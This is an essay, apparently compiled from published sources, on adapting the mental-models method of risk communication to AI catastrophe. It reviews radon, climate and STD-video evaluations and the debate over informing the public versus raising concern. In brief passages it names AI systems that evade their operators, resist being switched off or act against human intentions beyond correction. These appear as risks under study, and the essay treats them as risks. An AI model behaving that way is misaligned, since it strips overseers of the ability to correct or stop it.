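# The Mental-Models Approach to Risk Communication Applied to AI Catastrophe

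## How the mental-models method works and what AI catastrophe means

The mental-models approach to risk communication is a method for deciding what to tell people about a hazard. Researchers diagram what specialists know about how the harm happens, interview members of the public to learn how they think it happens, and write a message about the differences that matter for people's choices. They then test the message on the kind of people who will receive it. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, count dozens of applications over about thirty years, including vaccines, river floods, industrial accidents and breast implants.

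AI catastrophe means harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over society's future. The mental-models method is awkward to apply to such an event because none has happened, and the method's first users worked largely on hazards that specialists could measure.

### Hazards, models and a fall on the stairs

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the probability that it will. The paper *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* makes the same distinction and separates both from people's beliefs. For example, a loose stair carpet is a hazard, and the chance that it makes someone fall this year is a risk. The resident's belief about the carpet may be wrong, but it still determines whether they tack it down.

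A mental model is a person's understanding of how something comes about, which they use to draw conclusions and choose actions. People also apply it to cases nobody has explained to them, so one error in the model can lead to several wrong conclusions. The review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* cites a definition that includes erroneous assumptions, value judgements and uncertainty as well as knowledge. A lay model is a non-specialist's mental model of a hazard, such as a heart surgeon's model of flooding.

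The expert model is a diagram of what specialists know about how a hazard arises and how people can reduce it. Researchers compare lay models against it. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, a chapter in the method's main handbook, notes that no single expert needs to hold all the information in the model, especially in such explicit form.

The drawing usually takes the form of an influence diagram, in which boxes stand for events, conditions or choices and an arrow means that one affects another. Decision analysts devised such diagrams to summarise uncertain situations in which somebody has to choose. Here is a small one for a fall on the stairs, with each phrase standing for a box:

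```
brighter bulb --> visibility --+
                               +--> misplaced foot --+
hurrying ----------------------+                     +--> fall --> injury


|               ^
loose carpet ----------------------------------------+               |
holding the rail ------------------------------------+     age ------+
```

The diagram is easiest to read from the right. Injury depends on whether a person falls and on their age, since the same fall does more damage at eighty than at twenty. A misplaced foot or a loose carpet makes a fall more likely, and a hand on the rail makes it less likely. The bulb and the rail are choices, and following the arrows forward from a choice shows what it can affect. In this diagram, the bulb affects falls only through visibility and foot placement, so it can't prevent someone from tripping on the carpet. A reader could rightly object that good light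 also helps people spot a loose edge, because leaving out an arrow is as much a judgement about the world as including one.

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff explain that an arrow belongs from one factor to another wherever knowing the first should change what you expect of the second. Age is included for this reason, because it improves the forecast even though nobody can choose it.

Arrows can also have numbers attached. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people misplace a foot in 3 of every 1,000 descents in the dark and in 1 of every 1,000 in good light, and that one misplaced foot in ten leads to a fall. The probability of falling by this route is then 3/1,000 × 1/10, or 3 in 10,000 descents, in the dark, and 1 in 10,000 with the new bulb. Two people who disagree about the bulb may disagree about whether the arrow exists or only about its strength. The bulb may still be worth a little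 money if the arrow is weak, but it is a waste if there is no arrow.

Some residents' beliefs differ from the drawing. One resident blames falls on old age and clumsiness and doesn't consider light, so he has no reason to change the bulb. Another is sure that thick socks grip polished wood better than bare feet do. This is a misconception, a lay belief that conflicts with well-established evidence. A neighbour mentions something the safety engineer who made the drawing had not thought of, which is that the only light switch is at the foot of the stairs, so people come down in the dark however bright the bulb is.

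All of these are gaps, meaning differences between the expert model and a lay model. The lay model may be missing something or have something wrong, or the experts may have left something out. A message should address only the gaps that involve decision-relevant information, which is information that could change which option a person chooses. The position of the switch is decision-relevant, but the chemistry of floor varnish probably isn't.

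### The five steps

The usual order of work, which *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach* adapts from the handbook, runs as follows.

1. Researchers build the expert model from the literature and from consultations with specialists. The product is an influence diagram, trimmed to the decisions that the message is supposed to help with.
2. They hold open interviews with a small, varied group from the intended audience, starting broadly and letting people use their own words. This yields a list of the beliefs that exist, in the language people use for them, which the researchers then compare with the diagram.
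3. They run a confirmatory survey, a structured questionnaire that measures how common the beliefs found in interviews are. Its results show which gaps are widespread enough to matter.
4. They draft a message. A good draft deals with the common, decision-relevant gaps and leaves out what readers already know or could not use.
5. They evaluate the draft on members of the audience and revise it. This step produces evidence on whether readers understand the subject better, or choose differently, than they would have without the message.

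A dozen long interviews can reveal a belief that no researcher would have thought to ask about, but they are too few to show whether 5% or 60% of the public shares it. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, who wrote the handbook, therefore use a questionnaire to estimate how common the beliefs revealed in the interviews are.

Published accounts divide the method into different steps. In *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) describe four, because they count the interviews and the survey as a single step of descriptive research. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also list five, but they separate choosing the relevant science from diagramming it, make comparing the models its own step, and have no separate survey. Readers of a study that followed "the mental-models approach" should check which parts its researchers carried out.

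What researchers learn from the public can also change the expert model. A food-safety study in Kenya, which Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recount, set out to explain why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. It found that consumers did not want to buy dipped birds because they feared the chemicals, which the experts had not known. Researchers then add the missing factor to the expert model and, if necessary, bring in a specialist who understands it. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin expect drafts to go through several rounds in which readers ask for simpler wording and technical experts check that the simpler wording is still true.

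### Where the method came from

The approach grew out of a project in Carnegie Mellon University's Department of Engineering and Public Policy. Its best-known authors are M. Granger Morgan, who headed the department, Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, and Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, who joined the project as young researchers. The four published the method in journal articles from 1992 and then in a handbook, *Risk Communication* (2002). The handbook's preface lists psychologists, an economist and engineers in the original team, a mix that suits a method requiring some people to establish how a hazard works and others to establish how people understand it. The National Science Foundation provided the core funding.

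The mental-models method was a reaction against a common way of producing leaflets and warnings. *Our Mental Models Approach* describes communicators who ask technical experts what people should be told, then circulate the draft among staff or expert committees for approval. This process doesn't require anyone to find out what the audience already believes. Readers miss the point or get annoyed, and the communicators, having done everything their employers expected, may conclude that the public is stupid or hysterical. Some messages written this way did work. The handbook's preface gives the example of "don't smoke in bed", which was simple enough to work without audience research. Complex and unfamiliar technologies are harder to explain without it.

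Fischhoff's 1995 article *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* places the method in a longer history by listing the beliefs that risk managers tend to pass through. They start with "All we have to do is get the numbers right", then move on to telling people the numbers, and then to explaining what the numbers mean. Later they try showing people that they have accepted similar risks before, or that the risk is a good deal for them. Later still, they try treating people nicely and making them partners. The list ends with "All of the above" because each stage builds on the earlier ones without replacing them. Fischhoff called the account speculative because no one had documented the history systematically, and it is better read as a practitioner's recollection than as a finding, but it does explain why the method keeps both the technical analysis and the conversation with the audience.

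Kara Morgan and Fischhoff contrast the approach with the deficit model, which assumes that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge. They put much of the blame on scientists who never asked what people needed to know. A sceptic could reply that the method still compares lay beliefs with an expert standard and usually corrects the lay beliefs. Whether this complaint is fair depends on how good the expert standard is.

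### The kinds of AI catastrophe

Three routes to catastrophe recur in discussions of AI, and they need different boxes and arrows.

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In a catastrophic case, a group might use an AI system to help make and release a biological weapon.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This can happen even if no one wanted it.

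In a gradual loss of human influence, companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more work and decisions to AI systems, without any such moment of breakdown. Each has reasons that look sensible at the time, but people collectively end up with little say in where their society goes.

These headings overlap with the official classification in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which synthesises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the classification has three categories: malicious use; malfunctions, which include possible loss of control; and systemic risks, which include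 risks to human autonomy. The last category only loosely matches gradual loss of influence. All three also cover much more than catastrophe. Malicious use includes ordinary crime, and systemic risks include effects on the labour market, which could be serious without threatening anyone's survival.

Separating these routes matters in a mental-models study because their diagrams differ. A diagram of misuse starts from a person with a motive, and some of its choices concern who gets access to what. A diagram of loss of control starts from how developers build and test a system. In a diagram of gradual loss of influence, it may be hard to tell which box represents the accident. A person can have a detailed lay model of one route and none of another, so an interviewer who asks about "AI catastrophe" without finding out which route the person has in mind will misread the answer.

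### The premise that the experts know better

The mental-models method assumes, as *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach* states explicitly, that a scientifically accurate expert model will be technically more accurate than the public's mental model. This claim covers only technical accuracy. The same review grants that people judge a risk partly by how controllable and familiar it is, matters on which experts may be less informed than the public. Technical accuracy also doesn't determine how much risk is worth bearing.

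Within that limit, the premise is easy to accept for stairs, or for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and that instruments can detect. It allows researchers to treat a difference between the two models as something for the message to repair, mark survey answers right or wrong, and count a reader's movement towards the diagram as improvement. If the diagram contained a serious error, every later step could go smoothly without correcting it. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach* raises a related worry that when the same researchers write both the message and the knowledge questions, the method sets its own criteria for success. High scores then show that readers have learned the diagram, which is an improvement only if the diagram is right.

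Interviews with lay people can reveal some of the specialists' errors, as the Kenyan consumers showed. But they are most likely to do so when lay people have direct experience of the subject, such as what they will buy or where the light switch is. Few members of the public could tell if specialists had overestimated how readily a future AI system would evade its operators.

This is why the premise needs checking in the case of AI catastrophe. There is no past case to check a diagram against, and well-qualified experts disagree about how one would happen. Some arrows will be contested links, meaning arrows whose existence or strength qualified experts dispute. If half of a panel would draw an arrow and the other half would erase it, a lay person who leaves it out agrees with half of the panel, and calling that a misconception would be taking sides. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin hold that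 ethics requires panels on contested and value-laden topics to include experts with opposing views. Even with such a panel, the researchers still have to decide what to draw.

The premise still holds in some places, though. IISD reports that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A person who sees a chatbot get an easy question wrong and concludes that such systems can do nothing difficult is mistaken, and a message could justifiably correct that belief. Experts have less authority on whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off, because that is a forecast. The premise therefore has to be checked separately for each arrow. The check will probably be hardest for the most serious risks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that some of the risks are already visible in real harms,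 while others remain uncertain but potentially severe.

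## What the method achieved on radon, climate change and other hazards

The Carnegie Mellon researchers took the method furthest on radon, from a diagram to brochures that they tested against a government one. Radon fits the method's premise that experts know more than the public, and a householder can act on a high reading. If the method failed on radon, it would be hard to defend for a hazard that specialists understand less well.

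### Radon in the home

Radon forms in soil and rock, seeps into houses through the basement and builds up in the indoor air. It decays into radioactive particles that can cause lung cancer when people inhale them. In an influence diagram, arrows run from the soil and the gaps in the floor to the indoor concentration, and from the concentration and the hours spent at home to the risk of cancer. The householder's two main choices are whether to measure the gas and whether to pay for work that keeps it out or ventilates it away.

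In *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, Granger Morgan (1997) describes a failed first attempt to find out how householders thought about radon. Engineering students recorded interviews with their friends, who realized within minutes that the interviewer knew a lot about radon and started asking the questions themselves. The researchers then hired a public health nurse and trained the nurse to repeat what people had said and ask for more, without adding any information.

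The most important mistaken belief was that radon contaminates a house permanently. According to Morgan, about a third of Americans believed this, and he thinks it was a sensible guess given what they knew. They had heard of nuclear materials that stay radioactive for a long time and of pesticides that linger, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products disappear quickly. Radon itself has a half-life of 3.8 days, so if no more gets into the house, less than 1% remains after four weeks, even with the windows shut.

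The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't know about this belief when it mailed hundreds of thousands of copies of its first guide, which told people to measure the radon in their homes. Granger Morgan explains what that advice meant to someone who thought contamination was permanent. A high reading would reveal a problem they couldn't fix and leave them with a moral dilemma if they ever sold the house, so they might quite rationally decide not to measure. The guide's advice was correct, but a reader who fully understood it could still have had a good reason to ignore it.

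This is probably the best argument for interviewing people before writing to them. But it is a reconstruction, and Morgan gives no count of households that skipped the test for this reason. Morgan also reports that the EPA's second version was much better after the Carnegie Mellon team had briefed the agency at length, but Morgan took part in the briefing and so is not an independent judge.

Two studies published in 1994 evaluated the team's own brochures. In the first, Atman and colleagues compared their text with seven existing brochures, without involving any readers. According to *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, the new text was no better in coverage but was better structured. The second, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom and colleagues, 1994), tested two of the team's brochures and one from the EPA on readers. Some readers thought aloud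 as they read. The researchers also set practical problems and a true-false test of 58 statements, on which people could answer "maybe true" or "don't know" rather than guess.

Readers of the new brochures knew more and commented on them more favourably. But these readers were undergraduates, many of whom presumably had no basement to worry about, and the study did not check whether they later tested their homes for radon.

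Which brochure is best also depends on the measure. EPA's *Communicating radon risk effectively* describes a trial of four experimental booklets. Each either gave figures or relied on words, and either told readers what to do or left them to weigh it up. The researchers compared these with the agency's guide and a one-page fact sheet. They tested how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the reading in their own home, and whether they felt able to decide about repairs. The fact sheet did badly, and none of the other five publications was clearly best on all three measures. A persuasive booklet that relied on words raised quiz scores most, while those with figures did more to align people's sense of the risk with their readings.

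A more recent experiment, which did not use the mental-models method, suggests another reason why knowledge may not lead to testing. In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023), researchers gave information to a nationally representative sample of 1,700 adults. The information strengthened their belief that exposure would harm them, but not their belief that they were likely to be exposed. Someone who accepts that radon causes cancer but assumes their own house is free of it has no reason to buy a test.

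### Climate change and the ozone hole

The early studies on climate change are more useful for identifying what people misunderstood than for proving that a message worked. The people Bostrom, Read and colleagues interviewed for papers published in 1994 misunderstood how global warming happens, though they thought it was bad and highly likely, and many thought it had already begun.

Granger Morgan reports that laypeople tended to confuse climate change with the thinning of the ozone layer, a separate problem in which chemicals once common in spray cans let more ultraviolet light through the atmosphere. They therefore listed spray cans as a cause of warming, and skin cancer as an effect. Some took the word "greenhouse" literally and expected a hot, steamy climate. Few specifically linked climate change to carbon dioxide or energy use.

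The researchers then turned these ideas into a questionnaire and gave it to 177 well-educated lay people. Most did not understand that any significant warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide, or that burning fossil fuels was the largest human source of it.

This error can affect people's decisions. A voter who blames pollution in general will support general pollution rules but may have no view on power stations. A shopper who blames spray cans may change deodorants and feel they have done their part. The United States had already banned the ozone-destroying chemicals from most spray cans, but respondents seemed largely unaware of the ban. A poll that asked only how worried people were would have missed these misunderstandings, because the respondents were already worried.

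The evidence on the cure is thinner. The handbook by Morgan and colleagues reprints a brochure on global warming, but none of the dozen evaluations in *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach* tested a message on climate change itself. The nearest of them concerned ways of generating electricity. A diagnosis can also go out of date when a subject is constantly in the news. Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues returned to it in 2010 with a paper called *Now What Do People Know about Climate Change?*

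### Nuclear power in space

Some spacecraft carry a nuclear energy source, and an accident at launch could release radioactive material. Michael Maharik and Fischhoff wrote a brochure about this risk and tested it in 1993 on members of a nature society. Because it was more than 50 pages long, readers could concentrate on the parts that interested them. The readers then judged 66 statements covering the expert model and common misconceptions.

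*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach* reports that readers of this brochure knew more than the comparison groups but did not differ in their attitude to the technology. The researchers had not assigned people to the brochures at random, so the groups may have differed from the start, and members of a nature society may already have had firm views on nuclear power.

The result would be a failure if the brochure was meant to build support for nuclear-powered spacecraft or opposition to them, but not if it was meant to help people judge for themselves, since two people can know the same facts and still disagree about whether a mission is worth the risk. The reviewers point out that attitude was the sensible thing to measure here because individuals can do nothing about the hazard themselves. Homeowners can test their basements for radon, but people can have a say over nuclear-powered spacecraft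 only as citizens, and in that respect this case is closer to AI catastrophe than radon is.

### A video that worked once

The method's most impressive early result concerns sexually transmitted disease (STD). *What Could You Do?* was an interactive video in which teenage girls face situations that typically lead to sex and the viewer chooses what they do next. innovations-report's *Carnegie Mellon interactive-video DVD helps teens avoid sexually transmitted diseases* describes a trial with 300 girls in the Pittsburgh area, which Julie Downs and colleagues published in 2004. They compared the video with a brochure and with a book that contained the same information. The book was a content-matched control, meaning that it differed from the video only in design.

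Girls in all the groups learned about the same amount, but those who saw the video were less likely to report having sex in the first three months. This difference did not continue in the next three months. By six months, girls in the comparison groups were about twice as likely to have been diagnosed with an STD.

These findings make it hard to credit the choice of facts for the video's effect, because the girls given the book had the same facts. The video also had pauses in which viewers mentally rehearsed what they would do in the same situation. Downs, Ashcraft and colleagues (2018), in *Video Intervention to Increase Perceived Self-Efficacy for Condom Use*, infer that the medium itself had an effect. The interviews still deserve some credit, because they showed the designers which situations to stage. But the drop in diagnoses is poor evidence that filling gaps in people's knowledge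 protects them, since the girls who watched the video knew no more afterwards than those given the book.

The US government then paid for an updated version, *Seventeen Days*, with a more diverse cast and more about birth control. Eichner, Salaway and colleagues tested it in 20 clinics (*Evaluation of Seventeen Days in Ohio, Pennsylvania, and West Virginia*, 2015). A computer randomly assigned 1,317 sexually active girls and young women, aged 14 to 19, to watch *Seventeen Days* or a video on safe driving. Six months later, 37.1% of the *Seventeen Days* group reported that they had either abstained or used a condom every time in the previous three months, against 38.2% of the driving group. The researchers found no significant effect on abstinence or pregnancy either. In the *Seventeen Days* group, 8.6% tested positive for an infection, against 7.4% of the driving group.

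A benefit should have been easier to find here than in 2004, because the comparison video was about driving rather than sex. But the trial had serious problems. Only 674 participants, about half, completed the six-month survey. A programming error erased some of the answers about protection, and the researchers had to assume that 150 of the 674 had not used a condom because their answers were missing. Only 61% of those assigned to the intervention video completed its core 35 minutes.

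In *Evaluation of Video Intervention on Sex-Related Psychosocial and Behavioral Outcomes*, Murray, Ashcraft and Downs give the developers' main reply, which is that the trial was underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to reliably detect a real difference in behaviour. The plan had called for 1,628. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the true difference between eight percentage points worse and six points better. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one unless the people who dropped out were very different from those who stayed.

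The US government's evidence review, in *Study Details*, rated the trial's quality as high and reported no significant effect on behaviour. It excluded the pregnancy and infection results because too many participants were missing from those tests.

Downs and colleagues did find one gain in the same trial, which was that the *Seventeen Days* group felt more confident about getting condoms after six months. But when the trial began, condom use was associated with confidence in negotiating with a partner, not with confidence in getting condoms. The gain is therefore a weak sign that participants would go on to behave more safely.

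Murray and colleagues concluded that a video needs to be combined with features of traditional programmes, such as a sense of connection with other people. Carnegie Mellon University describes a group version, *Your Move*, which adds activities and discussion to the same footage. Researchers there put it into a separate randomised trial. Bittel reports in *Evidence-Based Sex Education Programs, Available for Free Throughout 2026* that the university is offering both programmes free throughout 2026. The label "evidence-based" is fair given the 2004 trial, but the larger trial gives it little support.

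### Twelve evaluations in twenty years

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach*, by Boase and colleagues, is a scoping review, which surveys a field quickly, without the exhaustive search and quality checks of a full systematic review. They searched the literature in February 2014 and found more than 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 that had gone on to develop a message and evaluate it. Five of the 12 had assigned people to messages at random, which guards against comparing groups that already differed.

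The review's abstract is more favourable than its full text. It states that all 12 studies tested their message against a control, but according to the full text only eight did. Of the other four, two compared different formats of their own material, and one questioned residents of a Mexican town before and after giving them a comic book about carbon monoxide. The last compared readers' scores with the 50% they would have got by guessing.

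The review also reports that all 12 found some benefit. But its table shows no difference between the groups on any outcome for a German study of contraceptive brochures by Vogt and Schaefer (2012). Women in both groups learned something, so the mental-models brochure did some good, but no more than the other brochure.

One of the five randomised studies compared only formats, for material on transplanting animal organs into people. The other four compared a mental-models message with something else, and they allow a fairer test:

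| Mental-models message | Compared with | Knowledge | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon brochures (1994) | An existing brochure; an unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments |
| Video on STDs (2004) | A book with the same facts; a brochure | No difference | Less sex for three months; fewer diagnoses |
| Booklet on mobile-phone masts (2011) | A newspaper article; a text about a Swiss abbey | Better | Choices about where to put masts relied more on evidence |
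| Contraceptive brochure (2012) | A brochure that followed standard advice on patient information | No difference | No difference in attitudes or intentions |

People learned more from the mental-models messages than from an older brochure, a newspaper article or a text about an abbey, but not more than from a book with the same facts or a brochure written according to recognised guidance. Four studies are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that the method improves on messages written without much thought for the reader, and that other careful methods may do as well.

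Boase and colleagues caution that only four studies tested the message specifically on the people it was meant for. They also caution that they searched only peer-reviewed journals, so they may have missed unpublished studies in which a brochure made no difference. The method's inventors took part in seven of the 12 studies, but their results were not noticeably better than other researchers'.

Few evaluations have appeared since 2014, and the largest is the *Seventeen Days* trial. Researchers have continued to use the early steps without the late ones. For *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, Berg, Shortt and Thune (2022) interviewed 15 people in Norway about COVID-19 and compared their answers with an expert model drawn from the public health institute's website. They found that people attached different meanings to terms such as "reproduction number",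 and that information about the disease's consequences caused panic in some and awareness in others. Both findings would help someone writing a leaflet, but the study did not test one.

### Whether the tests were fair, and what they cost

In most of these studies, the researchers wrote both the message and the knowledge test, a practice that Boase and colleagues worry about. In the 2004 trial, the book gave its readers the same facts as the video, and the video's viewers had no advantage in knowledge.

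A defender can answer that the method's main purpose is to choose which facts to include. If a government brochure never says that radon can be removed from a house, and its readers then get that question wrong, the brochure has left out something they needed. A comparison that first added the missing fact would hide that failure. This is a good reply for questions that matter to a decision, but not for those that are on the test only because the answer was in the diagram. Bostrom and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by setting practical problems, which required readers to use what they had learned. It would be better still to record how many households went on to test for radon.

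The case for testing drafts on their audience is stronger, and part of it comes from outside the 12 evaluations. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association asked three leading specialists in risk communication to advise plant managers on how to compare risks. The specialists wrote 14 sample passages, some as good examples and some as bad. Granger Morgan recounts that a Carnegie Mellon team then asked several groups of Americans to rate how acceptable the passages were, and found no correlation between their ratings and what the specialists had expected. Morgan does not blame the specialists, who had read the literature carefully. Even experienced professionals are bad at predicting how readers will react to a message, and Morgan's group found important problems in its own drafts in every evaluation it ran.

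The method takes time and money. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the grant for updating the STD video and running the trial was $7.4 million over five years. A brochure should cost far less, but it still requires long interviews, reading many pages of transcripts and a survey. Boase and colleagues suggest that a quicker approach might be nearly as effective. The studies they found can't show whether it would be, because few describe how the competing messages were developed.

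A communicator with a small budget could do the interviews and skip some of the rest. Granger Morgan found that new ideas became rare after about 20 interviews, because by then most common beliefs have come up. If a third of the audience holds a belief, and those who hold it mention it when they talk, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen people brings it up is (2/3)^20, or about 3 in 10,000. The EPA could almost certainly have discovered the belief in permanent contamination this way before it printed its first guide. A belief held by only one person in twenty, however, has about a 36% chance of never coming up.

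Interviews without a survey can also make a rare belief look common. In an early study of electric and magnetic fields, one person explained that radiation leaks out of nuclear power plants, travels along the power lines and leaks off onto people. The researchers thought this misconception was a serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anyone else believed it.

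## Whether the goal is to inform decisions or to raise concern

The success of Maharik and Fischhoff's brochure on nuclear-powered spacecraft depends on its purpose. Anyone who applies the mental-models method to AI catastrophe must likewise choose a goal before interviewing people. The goal could be to help people make decisions that fit their own values, whatever they decide. It could also be to make more people worried about AI, so that they press governments to act.

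### What the goal decides

The same interviews can produce different lists of gaps depending on whether the goal is to inform decisions or to raise concern. One man might support strict limits on AI because he believed a faked news clip of a robot uprising. If the goal is to inform, a message should correct his misconception even if he then cares less about limits. If the goal is to raise concern, he already supports what the campaigners want, and correcting him might lose a supporter. Another interviewee might follow the experts' dispute fairly well and think limits would do more harm than good. She has little left to learn from a message meant to inform, but campaigners would still need to win her over.

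The goal also affects what goes into the message and how it is evaluated. In Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff contrast a classroom, where the teacher decides which topics matter, with risk communication, where the audience's decisions determine them. A campaigner would instead include a fact because it moves people. A team trying to inform decisions would test what readers understand and whether their choices follow from what they value, while a team trying to raise concern would count worried people, signatures or letters to representatives.

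A vague goal can hide whether a communicator wants to inform decisions or raise concern. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for groups that work on threats to humanity's survival, uses "inform people about AI risk" as its example of a goal too broad to be useful, because it identifies no audience or action. The guide suggests instead informing people about AI risks to motivate them to choose careers that reduce those risks. This goal is much easier to plan for and measure, but it assumes what the reader should decide. Helping computer science students judge whether to work on AI safety would be just as specific, and students who decided against it after careful thought would still count as a success.

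Many communicators set out to raise or lower concern. ITRC, a coalition of US environmental regulators, states in a fact sheet that most communication about newly recognised pollutants takes one of two approaches, which it credits to Sandman. "Precaution advocacy" urges people to act against a risk, while "outrage management" tries to calm people who see the risk as larger than it is. In both cases the communicator has judged that the audience worries too little or too much. Toxicity measurements can support that judgement for a pollutant, but experts disagree about how much worry is appropriate for AI catastrophe.

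### The case for informing

*Improving Risk Communication* (1989), from the US National Research Council, gives the fullest statement of this position. It judges communication by whether the people involved understand the issues better and are satisfied that they know enough, within the limits of available knowledge, rather than by whether they accept the communicator's arguments. It gives a more exact test for officials with a decision to make, who are adequately informed if all the remaining available information would give them no reason to change their choice.

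The same test applies to voters, and it doesn't depend on how they vote. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, a fully informed person may still choose to smoke, skydive or leave a seat belt unbuckled, so behaviour is a poor measure of whether a message informed anyone.

In 1995 Fischhoff described the best that risk communication could achieve as "fewer, but better conflicts". Clear messages would prevent conflicts caused by misunderstanding and forestall some unacceptable projects, so people could argue about their real disagreements. He did not consider avoiding all conflict a legitimate goal, because communicators should not hide a bad deal. His list of the stages that risk managers go through is partly a record of attempts at persuasion that disappointed them. For example, he objected that showing people they have accepted similar risks before proves little, since they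 can reasonably accept a large risk for a large benefit and refuse a small risk that brings no benefit.

Fischhoff used Merz's work on an operation on the arteries in the neck to show how an informer can find the facts that matter to a decision. Merz modelled the patient's decision and calculated how much each possible side effect would matter to it. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. On this view, doctors should hide nothing, but their main duty is to make sure that patients understand those few. Doctors can use Merz's calculation to select facts without assuming that the patient ought to have the operation.

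Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin treat informing people as an ethical duty. The decisions they want to inform include whether to support a climate policy and how to cope with a changing climate at home. Because it covers policy decisions, their version of the goal suits a hazard that most people can affect only as citizens.

The National Research Council committee applied its standard to alarm as well as reassurance, though someone who warns of AI catastrophe might reply that the standard was a response to a different abuse. In the 1980s the persuaders were often companies and agencies trying to reassure people, and the abstract of *Risk analysis* (1989) says that effective communication does not mean luring people into accepting risks they fear. But the committee's example was an anti-drug campaign in which sports stars urge teenagers to stay away from heroin. The campaign succeeds for its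 sponsors if it prevents some addictions, even if nobody learns anything, but the committee distinguished this from successful risk communication.

The National Research Council explains that its committee's recommendations were for government agencies and large private corporations. The committee declined to advise organisations on how to make recipients act as the communicator wants, but it did not tell campaigners to stop campaigning.

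### The case for raising concern

Mobilising people is a public service if the danger is real and they have little attention to spare. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* on behalf of the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for rules on AI. Their argument starts from salience, or how high the public ranks an issue among important problems. Most people favour strong regulation of AI when asked, but rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment. When salience is low, officials and lobbyists largely decide policy among themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues expected them to favour speed over safety in the United States. They therefore argue that someone has to raise the salience of AI before the important decisions are made.

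Even Fischhoff partly accepts this. In *Climate Talk* in 2016, he asked why the response to a catastrophic threat had been so sluggish, and observed that jobs, children and health take up people's attention. A message has to be noticed before it can inform anyone. He wanted climate activists to test their messages instead of trusting their hunches, but he didn't want them to stop.

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless advise against leading with extinction, for three psychological reasons. First, according to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and push the reminder away. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI systems speed up their own improvement feels unrealistic. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

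They also cite polls and internet searches. The share of people concerned about losing control of AI had held at around 60% in various polls. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent researchers signed a public warning in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

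The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an obvious counterexample, because it affected opinion despite being about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities. This is plausible but hard to test. They also concede that they infer their psychological argument from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

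Their alternative is to begin with harms that people already recognise. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Two groups seemed especially easy to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry mainly about their own jobs and finances, while "World Guardians" are more affluent, often sign petitions and worry more about other people. Campaigners would then direct their concern towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. The authors admit that the plan could stall at much smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

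### The test of eighteen messages

Seismic tested its advice on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least compelling, a technique called maximum difference scaling.

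Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, and most consistently across different wordings. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

The ranking of these 18 messages is probably reliable. Every respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each one appeared about 3,500 times. Forced choices also prevent respondents from calling everything very important. But a theme's score depends on only three messages, so one can lower it considerably. The mental health average fell largely because of a single message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

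A more serious limitation is that the method measures only relative appeal. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if a message's score is its "most" picks minus its "least" picks, the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero, however good or bad the messages are. Existential risk could therefore finish last even if all three of its messages made people more concerned, and a first place for jobs wouldn't show that its messages did. To measure the effect on concern, the researchers would have needed a group that read nothing, or a measure of concern before and after. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence. The two results are compatible, because an article can alarm people and still appeal to them less than a message about their jobs.

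Trippenbach and colleagues present their ranking as a guide to which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they report no measure of whether anyone did. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead to such action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

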